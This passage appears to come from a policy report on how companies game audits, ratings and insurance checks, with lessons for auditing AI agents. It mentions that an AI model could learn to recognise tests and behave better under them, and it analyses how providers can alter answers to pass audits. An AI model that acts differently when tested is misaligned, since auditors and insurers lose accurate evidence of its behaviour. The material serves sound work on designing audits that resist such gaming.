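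The banks also had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could often work out the likely rating before asking for one. If they did not like an agency's view, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and perhaps use another agency.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that rating agencies raised their ratings above what their models supported when a competitor made more lenient assumptions. AAA layers rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If banks had only been picking the most generous agency, a second AAA rating should have been a good sign, because two agencies had independently approved the layer. An insurer should therefore be careful about treating two AI certificates as twice the evidence, especially if the certifiers compete for the same customers.

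### Volkswagen's hidden test mode

Volkswagen gamed US emissions tests without the help of a lenient auditor. The company could sell its diesel cars in the United States only if they met a limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. Software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

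The deception came to light because researchers measured the exhaust in a setting that the software did not detect as a test. An honest laboratory repeating the official test could have passed the car every time, so assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would not have helped.

In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid West Virginia University to study three diesel cars in ordinary driving. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on various routes, mostly in California. One car covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, much of it on highways between California and Washington State. The team also had two of the cars tested in the California regulator's laboratory.

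One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit on the road by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). These results gave regulators a reason to press Volkswagen for an explanation, though they did not reveal the software. In September 2015, the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The formal notice that month covered cars going back to the 2009 model year, so cars with the software had been passing the tests for about six years.

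Other diesel cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. In a 2017 study of 11 major markets, researchers working with the ICCT found that certified light diesel vehicles emitted 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limit on average. Real driving can be harder on an engine than a laboratory test, so this doesn't mean most carmakers had software like Volkswagen's. But the ICCT later judged that many European diesels built before on-road testing began in 2017 probably contained illegal software. When government authorities tested cars under controlled conditions, 77% to 85% of results, depending on the generation of car, exceeded a threshold for suspicion that the ICCT set itself. A result above it is reason to investigate a car but doesn't prove cheating.

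Competition may also have contributed here. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that combined real emissions data with measures of how many similar cars were available to buyers, and linked fiercer competition to more cheating. Like Marlpit, and unlike the New York garages, the carmakers were competing to sell the product being tested.

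### Evidence that audits can improve what they measure

The Gujarat trial is also the best evidence in this group that an audit can bring real improvement. The factories faced the same pollution limits and the same regulator under both systems, but the worst polluters cut their emissions when the auditors' reports became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per factory, including the cost of cutting pollution, and brought about $7,300 in benefits. They call these figures tentative, partly because the damage from each unit of pollution is hard to value in dollars.

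Even the lenient system in New York probably did some good. Cars failed 7% of 28 million tests over four years, or roughly 2 million. To pass a retest, an owner usually had to get the car repaired. Owners whose cars kept failing could get a one-year exemption, but only after paying for more than $450 of repairs. Bennett and colleagues did not compare New York with a place that had no tests, so it is unclear how much cleaner the tests made the air.

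Credit ratings also kept some of their value. Even where Fitch was strongest, companies with poor ratings defaulted about twice as often as those with good ones. But investors who interpreted the ratings as they had before would have taken on more risk than they expected. This resembles Frankel and Kartik's result that a gamed score can still deserve some weight, but less than before.

Volkswagen's cars could meet the limit in the laboratory, so their pollution controls worked. The certification rules gave the company a reason to install these controls, but not to keep them fully on after the test. An AI developer could similarly build a strong safeguard to pass an audit, then relax it for customers who complain that the agent refuses too many requests.

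A reputation for accuracy can sometimes raise an auditor's fees as well. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even under Gujarat's old system. Perhaps a few factories wanted to know how much they were polluting, or expected the regulator to look more closely at their reports. Marlpit might pay more for a strict auditor if the store chain knew which audit firms were strict and cared about it.

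### Which lessons apply to AI audits?

Marlpit chooses and pays its audit firm, just as the Gujarat factories did, and a firm that gives it a failing result may not be hired again the next year. Marlpit now has few AIUC-1 auditors to choose from, which may help keep standards up. Evidence from New York, and less certainly from credit ratings, suggests that the pressure to be lenient could grow if many more auditors enter the market.

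AI companies can also prepare for a known test. The table compares how such preparation worked in each field and how an outsider could check the result.

| What was audited | Who chose the auditor | How the audited side could prepare | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat factories | Factory | Knew the dates of audit visits | Measure the same pollutants again |
| New York cars | Owner | Mechanic could erase stored faults | Run undercover tests of garages |
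| CDOs | Bank selling them | Had the rating software | Compare ratings with later defaults |
| Volkswagen diesels | Government controlled certification | Software recognised the test | Measure exhaust on the road |
| Marlpit's refund agent | Marlpit | Can learn what the test messages look like | Send new messages or count bad refunds |

The Volkswagen case may be even more relevant to AI than to cars. Volkswagen deliberately added a test mode to its software, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it. An auditor looking for fraud by Marlpit's staff would then find none.

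Back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, the engineering college repeated the auditor's measurement of the same pollutant at the same outlet, using the same methods, typically ten days later. Everyone agreed on the unit and the legal limit. If the college found 300 milligrams and the auditor had written 140, the gap was hard to explain away, at least if such gaps recurred.

Some AI failures are almost as easy to count. Suppose the auditor reports that Marlpit's agent paid out on 10 of 1,000 forbidden refund requests, and a back-checker sends another 1,000. Chance could easily explain 15 payouts in the second test, but it couldn't plausibly explain 60. This back-check could be cheaper than one in Gujarat, since nobody has to visit a factory or send samples to a laboratory.

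But the two sets of messages would have to be comparable. If the auditor used single requests in English and the back-checker used long arguments in Polish, the back-checker might find a serious weakness without showing that the auditor lied. Marlpit might also have changed the model in the ten days between the tests. A fair back-check would need access to the version the auditor tested and an agreed way of choosing messages. A test of the current version would still be useful to an insurer, but it wouldn't by itself show whether the auditor had reported the original results honestly.

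Other parts of an AI audit have no agreed unit. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether Marlpit has an adequate plan for incidents, or whether its staff supervise the agent closely enough. Repeating the audit would show how much their judgements differ, but neither judgement could be treated as the correct one. Very rare failures are also hard to check. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million conversations, the audit and the back-check will probably both miss it, and the insurer may learn of it only through losses, as bond investors did.

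For ordinary mistakes, the closest equivalent to driving the car on a real road would be counting forbidden refunds in the agent's conversations with customers. Marlpit controls the conversation logs, but the shops have their own payment records, which would make it harder for Marlpit to hide a month with many forbidden refunds.

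## What happened when insurers priced on safety records?

Insurers lose money when a safety record is wrong, but many have checked very little. Cyber insurers have relied mostly on customers' answers to questionnaires, and workers' compensation insurers use past claims, but American car insurers paid for their own crash tests. Companies found ways to look safer than they were under all three methods, though the claims-based premiums and the crash tests seem to have made people safer.

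### The cyber insurance questionnaire

Cyber insurance covers the costs of data breaches and ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would learn from insurance claims which security measures worked and then give discounts to companies that used them.

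Most cyber insurers based their prices on revenue and industry rather than safety records, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), which summarises a longer paper they released that August. Insurers sent applicants long questionnaires, asking for instance whether they encrypt data and install software updates regularly, but could not easily tell good security from bad. A "yes" reveals little about how well a company does these things. For example, a company may use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts.

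Some insurers include security in the price. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, found a California policy that multiplied the premium by separate factors for security and past claims. But an insurer can have a precise formula without good evidence for the numbers in it. Slides presented to American insurance regulators, NAIC (2024), quote an underwriter whose firm rebuilt its ransomware model after heavy losses in 2020. The underwriter admitted that the new model came "from my understanding and not from real data".

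Competition also discourages closer checks, because an insurer that requires a week of testing may lose customers to one that only asks for a form. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, another summary of their paper, Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients, even though more accurate methods existed.

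### Travelers and the false "yes"

In 2022 International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber insurance. ICS answered yes to an application question about whether it required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for "administrative or privileged access", according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. Its chief executive had to sign a separate MFA attestation, according to JD Supra.

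Travelers issued the policy in April. In May, attackers installed ransomware on ICS's servers, apparently the company's second such attack in two years, according to Reed Smith (2022). Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had not used MFA to protect the servers. On 6 July it asked a federal court to cancel the $1 million policy, saying it would not have issued the policy if it had known this, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

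Taft, a law firm, thought Travelers might have trouble persuading a jury, but the case ended before trial. On 26 August, Travelers and ICS agreed that the policy was void from the beginning and would pay nothing to anyone for any past or future claim, Insurance Journal reported. The court entered the order four days later, according to the National Law Review. Because they settled, no court decided whether ICS had lied or had misunderstood the question.

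Travelers looked into the answer only after the attack. If insurers usually wait this long, a company risks fairly little by answering falsely. Suppose MFA on every server would cost a company $30,000, and the company has a 3% chance of a $500,000 attack during the year. If the insurer would discover the false answer after half of such attacks, the expected loss of cover is 0.03 × 0.5 × $500,000, or $7,500. Unless MFA would also prevent a good deal of uninsured damage, the company can expect to save money by falsely ticking "yes". The threat of cancellation has even less effect on a manager who sincerely believes the answer is true.

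Cancelling the policy saved Travelers money but came too late to protect the servers. It could also hurt outsiders with claims against ICS, because they could no longer collect under the policy.

### Do the answers predict claims?

An insurer could still use a questionnaire if the answers, true or not, separated risky customers from safe ones. Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, tested this by matching companies' answers to its own questionnaire with cyber claims and incident notices from the year ending in November 2021. For each security measure, *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* divides the chance of an incident among companies that said they lacked it by the chance among those that said they had it. A ratio of 2 means that the companies that said they lacked the measure had incidents twice as often.

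| What the company said it did | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Automatically enforced secure settings on its systems ("hardening") | 5.58 |
| Controlled administrator rights on individual computers | 2.92 |
| Ran advanced security software on computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Aimed to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Required MFA for all remote logins | 1.25 |
| Required MFA for all administrator access | 0.85 |
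| Required MFA for its most sensitive data or systems | 0.84 |
| Answered "yes" to all three MFA questions | 1.44 |

The question about MFA for administrator access is very similar to the one ICS lost its policy over. Companies that answered "yes" had incidents about 18% more often than those that answered "no". MFA is unlikely to have caused the extra incidents. Marsh McLennan tested each answer separately, without adjusting for other differences between companies, so those with MFA may have been larger and more attractive to criminals. Even so, an insurer that gave a discount for this answer alone would have given it to a slightly riskier group of customers.

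False answers could also make a good security measure look weak. Suppose companies without MFA have a 4% chance of an incident and companies with it have a 2% chance, so the true risk ratio is 2. If 40% of the companies that answer "yes" don't have it, the "yes" group's risk rises to 2.8% and the ratio falls to 1.43. The study can't show whether this happened, because nobody checked the answers.

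The high figure for hardening is also less useful than it looks, because 96% of companies said they did it. In a group of 1,000 companies, only 40 would have said "no", and if four of those had an incident, the ratio would depend on just those four. An insurer also cannot use a question to sort its customers when nearly all of them give the same answer.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a wider review, covers 18 studies of real organisations and individual accounts. In one study, MFA cut the risk of a break-in to Microsoft accounts by 99%. The review suggests that some of the benefit is lost when a company applies MFA unevenly across thousands of accounts. It concludes that how a company uses a security measure matters more than whether it can report having one.

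Insurers could therefore learn more by asking what percentage of a company's computers a security control covers, instead of whether the company has it. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that each additional 25% of laptops and workstations running software that detects attacks was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. A company can still exaggerate the percentage, but the insurer can check it against the software's own records.

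Many insurers now also check security without relying on a company's answers, by scanning the parts of its network that are visible from the internet. A Gallagher Re study that used such scans found that the worst 20% of companies were almost seven times as likely to make a claim as the best 20%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024). That is a much larger gap than most of the questionnaire studies found, though the studies measured different things, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Scans miss anything that isn't visible from the internet, and a company that knows what the scanner checks could fix only that.

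Pricing on revenue was also reasonable. An earlier Gallagher Re study, which the 2024 review cites, found that revenue was the most important predictor of whether a company would make a claim. A large company has more computers to attack. An insurer can therefore cover its losses by basing premiums on revenue, while giving customers almost no reason to improve their security.

### Workers' compensation and the missing injuries

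Insurance claims are harder to invent than answers on a form. In the United States, workers' compensation insurance pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of the lost wages, regardless of fault. The insurer starts with a premium based on the employer's payroll and the usual cost of injuries in its trade. For all but small employers, it then applies experience rating, which raises or lowers the premium according to the employer's own claims, usually over three years. Claims affect a large employer's premium more, because one bad year at a small firm may be chance.

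Suppose a roofing worker falls and breaks a wrist, and a claim would raise the company's premium by $4,000 a year for three years. A guard rail that prevented the fall would have saved the company $12,000, but it can save the same amount without one by persuading the worker to use sick leave and private health insurance instead of filing a claim.

There is decent evidence that employers do some real safety work when insurers price on safety records. Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007), in *Systematic Review of the Prevention Incentives of Insurance and Regulatory Mechanisms for Occupational Health and Safety*, found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. However, many studies of this kind count claims, so they can't distinguish a drop in injuries from a drop in reporting.

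Deaths are a better test because an employer can hardly hide them. Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that American workplace death rates would be at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation. The estimate covers the whole system, including the level of benefits, so it doesn't isolate the effect of experience rating. But it does suggest that the lower injury figures are not entirely due to underreporting.

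The evidence that employers suppress reports is also fairly strong. For *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed doctors and nurses who treat workplace injuries. Over a third said they had been pressured to give workers less treatment than they needed, so that the injury would not have to go on the employer's official log. The office found that employers had commercial reasons to keep injuries off the log, because they feared that recorded injuries would raise their workers' compensation costs and lose them bids for new work. The survey measured how many practitioners had met this pressure at all, so it does not show what share of injuries went unrecorded.

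A study of British Columbia by the Institute for Work & Health (2020), a Canadian research organisation, estimated that employers had pressured or induced between 4% and 13% of workers with injuries serious enough to claim for not to claim, or not to claim in full. Around half of the workers who probably qualified for compensation never applied, so most missing claims had other causes, such as workers not knowing they were entitled to anything. An insurer that treated every missing claim as gaming would greatly overstate the problem.

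Experience rating can produce both responses at the same company. In *Determinants of Firm Workplace Health and Safety and Claims Management Practices*, Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) surveyed firms in Quebec and found that those with experience-rated premiums put more effort into safety and managed claims more aggressively. This resembles the version of Marlpit with separate safety and compliance teams, where a larger reward leads to more of both kinds of work.

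Insurers have tried to reduce the incentive to hide small injuries. In many American states, the premium calculation counts only 30% of the cost of a claim that involves medical bills but no compensation for lost wages. An employer then has less to gain from paying the clinic itself and not reporting the injury. But it has a new reason to bring an injured worker back quickly to desk work, before the claim starts to include lost wages. Returning early may help the worker recover, or it may only reduce the cost of the claim.

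AI insurers could have the same problem if they priced on incidents that customers report. A shop that loses £40 to a wrong refund has good reason to tell Marlpit, but Marlpit can repay the shop without telling its insurer. Serious incidents would be harder to hide this way. For some AI failures, such as a hiring agent wrongly rejecting an applicant, the person harmed may never know there was something to report.

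### Crash tests and the passenger's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. The ratings mainly affect which cars people buy rather than premiums, which insurers generally base on each car model's claims. They are still a useful comparison for AI audits because the institute tests the product itself and carmakers care a great deal about the score.

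Good crash-test scores go with fewer deaths. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) compared ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's side-impact test with deaths on the road. When another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated "good" were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor". The study included only models with standard side airbags, so the difference wasn't simply due to some cars lacking them. Both researchers worked for the institute. People who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully, but that would better explain why they crash less than why they survive a crash.

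In 2012 the institute added a harder test, in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many cars did badly at first. Thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a "good" rating.

To see whether the passenger had benefited too, the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with a "good" rating on the driver's side (*Small Overlap Gap*, IIHS, 2016). Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a "good" rating there. The rest ranged from "acceptable" to "poor". In the worst of them, the Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the car's structure 13 inches further into the passenger's space than into the driver's.

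Some of these cars looked the same on both sides, so an inspector could not have found the difference without crashing them. But it would be unfair to group the carmakers with Volkswagen, because the driver's side was stronger on the road as well as in the laboratory. Cars are also often driven with the passenger seat empty, and the institute had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. Under the definition of gaming used here, the rating misled only people who took it as a measure of the whole car.

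Carmakers could protect passengers once someone measured that protection. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a "good" rating. It then made a decent passenger-side result a condition of its top award.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers will mostly repeat the history of cyber insurance. If lawmakers make AI companies liable for more harm, those companies will buy insurance, and the price of that insurance will largely determine whether spending on safety saves them money. But AI companies can keep many incidents secret, data on past losses soon goes out of date, and few insurers employ people who can examine an AI system. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to base premiums on a company's size and industry, so that customers will not get lower premiums by spending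 on safety.

Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that insurers can reduce payouts more cheaply by making it harder for victims to win in court than by preventing harm. In cyber insurance, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards failed, because a plaintiff might obtain the report. The insurer then lacks the information it needs to work out which safeguards prevent claims. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports, audits and tests directly. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to model.

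The main reply is Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurance start-up, so he has an interest in the answer. He says that AIUC did not fund the research and, in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), that he finished it before joining.

Trout accepts that insurance creates moral hazard and that insurers often do little about it. His question is when insurers prevent enough losses to outweigh it. He finds that this is more likely under the following conditions:

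- The customer is a large company. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention from insurers than smaller ones.
- A single loss could be catastrophic. An insurer can cover small, frequent losses cheaply at first and learn from the claims, but it can't afford to learn from a disaster.
- The law makes clear who pays, and harm appears soon. Asbestos claims arrived decades after the exposure, too late for a higher premium to change anyone's behaviour.
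- The insurer specialises in the industry, or its customers own it. An insurer owned by its customers is called a mutual, and its members pay for each other's accidents.
- The insurer has few competitors. Otherwise a rival can wait until it has paid to make a customer safer, then win that customer with a lower price.

Nuclear power meets most of these conditions. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium to what its inspectors find, so the record it prices on comes largely from its own staff. Pollution insurance also fits Trout's account. Studies he cites found that it reduced catastrophic pollution such as oil spills but sometimes made companies less careful about small, routine pollution.

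Trout and his critics interpret cyber insurers' record differently. In 2017, despite two major worldwide attacks that year, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims and related legal costs, well below the 40–60% that insurers usually aim for. Trout concludes that they priced the overall risk well. He attributes their heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, whereas Schwarcz and Wolff point to a surge in ransomware that insurers failed to predict. But even if Trout is right about the pandemic, healthy profits don't show that insurers made anyone safer. He concedes that little can be learned from the figures about whether insurers priced each customer correctly, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect even crude pricing to keep insurers solvent.

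Trout's better argument is that insurers can refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections. He says cyber insurers now agree on requiring MFA and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Marsh McLennan's results support requiring the detection software more than they support requiring MFA. ICS also shows that a requirement achieves little when a customer can meet it with a signature. Continuous scanning, which Trout says insurers have started to use, would make such requirements more credible wherever a scanner can detect the protection.

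Trout also argues that crude prices can do some good, because a company that uses more AI would pay more and might use less of it. This is plausible, and a premium based on revenue would have roughly that effect. But it would discourage careful companies from using AI as much as careless ones.

In workers' compensation, the estimate for workplace deaths supports Trout, since employers seem to have prevented real accidents when accidents cost them money. The suppressed claims support Schwarcz and Wolff's warning that companies will reduce what they have to pay for without reducing the harm. Trout's own evidence from this field is weaker. He credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers responsible for compensation, but machines, industries and working hours also changed in those years. And Fishback (1987),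 in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace*, found that deaths in coal mines rose after states adopted workers' compensation.

The crash tests support Trout's claim that insurers can fund safety research that no single company would pay for. Trout and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims and turned them into advice for doctors that helped reduce deaths sharply. In both cases insurers acted together and shared what they learned. Neither case is evidence that a discount for a good audit report would make a customer safer.

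In one study Trout cites, American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. The insurer measured how they drove, so claiming to drive safely would not have helped them. Safer drivers were also more likely to sign up, which is useful to the insurer but means the same offer might work less well on other drivers.

For frontier AI, Trout proposes that governments require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary. *AI Frontiers* has published a related proposal to have insurers verify AI developers. In a mutual, OpenAI would have a financial reason to care whether Anthropic's safety record was accurate, and the expertise to question it. But if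 courts judged negligence by industry standards, the members might also share an interest in keeping those standards low, a danger Trout raises for any monopoly insurer.

Marlpit meets almost none of Trout's conditions. It is small, its agent's mistakes are frequent and cheap, and several insurers may compete for its business. Trout expects insurers to put little effort into reducing losses of this kind, partly because a company whose product keeps failing will lose customers anyway. Marlpit's insurer could still test the refund agent on a few hundred new messages, which costs much less than inspecting a nuclear plant. If the insurer sends Marlpit a form instead, its record of Marlpit's safety will be roughly as unreliable as the one Travelers had of ICS.

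## Which audit rules catch misreporting, and which miss it?

An auditor can usually catch a company that exaggerates every report by the same amount, if each report covers enough cases. It is harder to catch one that exaggerates only between audits, or that shrinks its sample until the error could be chance. Each of these two tricks has a fairly simple remedy, but neither remedy works against the other trick. Signed test results and tamper-evident logs can show that nobody altered a record later, but not that the test was a good one or that the log is complete.

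### A rule for repeated reports

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure about its own system in each of 12 rounds. (Their separate model of incentives explained why a vendor might do only the visible minimum.) The auditor checks some of the rounds. In the version they revised in July 2026, the auditor learns the true figure in each round it checks, and flags the report if

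|reported − true| > ε + z√(p(1 − p)/n)

The left side is the size of the misstatement in either direction. On the right, ε (epsilon) is a fixed tolerance that the regulator allows whatever the sample size. Here p is the reported figure, as a proportion between 0 and 1, and n is the number of observations behind it. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far a proportion from a sample of that size typically differs from the true value by chance. The multiplier z is the number of standard errors the auditor allows. At z = 1.96, an honest report falls outside the margin by chance about one time in 20.

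Suppose Marlpit reports every quarter what share of disputed orders its agent settled correctly. It reports 50% when the true share is 45%, a misstatement of 0.05. With p = 0.5, z = 1.96 and ε = 0, the margin depends only on the number of disputes in the report:

| Disputes in the report | Margin | Misstatement of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000) = 0.031 | Flagged |
| 100 | 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.098 | Missed |

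Marlpit can therefore get the same false figure past the auditor by reporting on fewer disputes. By this formula, the auditor needs at least 385 disputes to catch a misstatement of 0.05. A large tolerance is even worse, because the false report would pass at any sample size if ε = 0.05.

The rule also flags some honest companies. When Burnat and Davidson audited an honest company with ordinary sampling error four times, it received at least one flag in about one run in six. Widening the margin to allow for the number of audits reduced this to 4% of runs. But with the wider margin, the auditor took an average of 4.2 rounds, rather than 2.7, to catch a company that chose the most flattering of five defensible measurements each round. If Marlpit could lose its certificate over a single flag, the delay would probably be worth accepting.

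### Sample floors, escalation and secret schedules

The table covers three companies that each misstate their figure by 0.05. The first misstates it in every report, using a sample of 1,000 observations. The second does the same but cuts the sample to 100. The third knows the audit dates and misreports only in rounds without an audit. Each entry is the average number of rounds that passed before the auditor flagged the company, so 2.0 means the auditor caught it in the third round, on average.

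| Auditor's policy | Every report, 1,000 observations | Every report, 100 observations | Only between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, in the sixth round | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Audit every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Audit four random rounds, announced in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Audit every third round and require 500 observations | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
| Plan two audits, but check every later round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |

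The minimum sample size, or sample floor, is the only policy here that catches the company with the small sample. It flags any audited report with fewer than 500 observations, regardless of the reported figure. At 500 the margin is about 0.044, so a company that meets the floor can't hide a misstatement of 0.05 either. But the floor doesn't distinguish a company that hides cases from one that has few customers. If Marlpit had only 300 disputes a quarter, the floor would flag it at every audit, even if it reported all of them honestly. The auditor could let small companies combine two quarters, but would then notice problems later.

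A company could also meet the floor and misstate its figure by 0.04 every time without being caught, because the rule judges each report separately. An auditor who averaged the gaps from four audits of 500 observations each would have a margin of about 0.022 and catch the misstatement.

Under the escalation policy, the auditor plans to check the fifth and ninth rounds, but checks every remaining round once it sees a gap above 0.04. It catches the first company later than most of the other policies because its first audit comes later. After that, every round is audited, so the company can misreport unseen in only four rounds, compared with eight when the auditor checks every third round, but escalation takes eight audits instead of four. Escalation fails against the company with 100 observations. The auditor sees the gap and checks eight rounds, but never flags a report because the gap always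 falls within the wide margin for a small sample. With a sample floor, the auditor would have flagged the company at the first of those audits.

None of the policies in the table catches a company that knows the audit dates. Picking the dates at random doesn't help if the auditor then announces them. When Burnat and Davidson kept the same kind of random schedule secret, the auditor took 1.3 rounds on average to catch a company that always misreported, and 2.1 to catch one that guessed the dates and reported honestly on those. It caught both companies in all 30 simulated runs. Quarterly retests of an AI agent have the same weakness if the vendor knows the dates, as Gujarat's factories knew when auditors would visit.

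The two companies that faced a secret schedule misreported in at least eight of the 12 rounds, which made them easy to catch. With four secret audits, a company that misreports in six rounds has a 97% chance of being audited in at least one of them. A company that misreports only once, perhaps just before its insurance renewal, has a two-in-three chance of not being audited in that round.

All these results come from synthetic data. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the misstatement and the tenfold cut in the sample to expose the rule's weaknesses, and did not fit either value to a real company. Their auditor also learns the exact truth whenever it looks, which an auditor of AI systems seldom can. They did not model payoffs either. The simulated company gains nothing by misreporting, faces no penalty, and behaves the same after the auditor catches it. The benchmark is useful for finding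 which trick gets past which rule, but not for predicting which trick a real company would choose or how many companies would try one.

### When the company can recognise the questions

A company that doesn't know the date of an audit may still recognise the auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements that came up in Japan. This removed some scams, but it made the library look much cleaner to the regulators than it was, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically.

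A company often needs to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor asks a lending model about 200 men and 200 women to check whether it approves them at similar rates. If the gap in approval rates is one percentage point too wide, the lender can pass by changing two of the 400 answers.

One defence is to mix in check questions whose true answers the auditor already has, for instance because it asked them earlier through the company's public service. If the company changes *m* of its *n* answers and the auditor has *k* check questions, the chance of catching it is

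1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

Here q is the chance that a check question looks like all the others to the company. Even if the company can never pick out the check questions (q = 1), 20 of them have only about a 10% chance of catching a company that changed two of its 400 answers, compared with 88% if it changed 40. Check questions therefore work well against a company that fakes much of the audit, but they will probably miss one that falls just short of the pass mark and changes a couple of answers to reach it.

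Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger pool of questions before the audit. The auditor then retrieves the answers it wants with a cryptographic method that hides which ones it took. Because the company doesn't know which two answers matter, it has to falsify many more to hide the same gap, and is more likely to get caught. *Manipulation-proof* in the title refers only to this stage of the audit, and the company could still change its model afterward.

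Asking more questions doesn't entirely solve that problem. According to *Fairness Auditing* (2026), a company that passes an audit with a limited number of questions can always deploy a somewhat less fair model afterwards, though more questions and a stricter pass mark leave it less room. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses another approach, in which the auditor compares the answers with what its own data lead it to expect. This works better if the company doesn't know what the auditor expects, since it could otherwise invent answers to match.

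### Giving every version the worst score in its group

Some metrics score two versions of the same thing differently, so a company can improve its result by switching versions. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study this problem in recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees next. A regulator might measure how much harmful material a platform recommends to children by running a detector that gives each item a score from 0 to 1. But the detector may miss a harmful video if the platform changes its caption or thumbnail.

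Suppose the detector gives a video 0.95 with its original caption and 0.15 with a reworded one, and the regulator accepts an average score of up to 0.20. A platform that recommends only the reworded version passes the audit, although everything it recommends is harmful. Burnat and Davidson's repair is to put equivalent versions in a group and give each of them the worst score in that group:

| Version of the same video | Detector's score | Score after the repair |
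|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reworded caption | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The platform now gains nothing by rewording the caption, and can pass only by recommending the video less. In the full version of this example, which has three harmful groups and four harmless items, Burnat and Davidson calculated what a platform would recommend if it maximized engagement within the limit of 0.20. All of its recommendations were harmful under the original scores, compared with 7.4% after the repair. When each version was given its group's average score instead of the worst, 14.6% were harmful. They also prove that their repair is the mildest one that treats equivalent versions alike and never lowers a score. The detector scores and engagement values are invented, so the percentages are not estimates for any real platform.

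The repair works only if the detector catches at least one version. If the detector gives every version of a harmful video a score of 0.05, the worst score in the group is also 0.05, and the platform can recommend the video as often as it likes.

It also depends on the regulator grouping items correctly. If the regulator doesn't recognize the reworded video as the same one, that version keeps its score of 0.15. If the regulator puts a harmless news report about the video in the same group, the news report gets 0.95. Burnat and Davidson warn that a low average error rate is not enough protection, because a platform can direct all its recommendations to the few items that the regulator has misjudged. Their guarantee also covers only versions on the regulator's published list, so it doesn't cover a video disguised in a new way.

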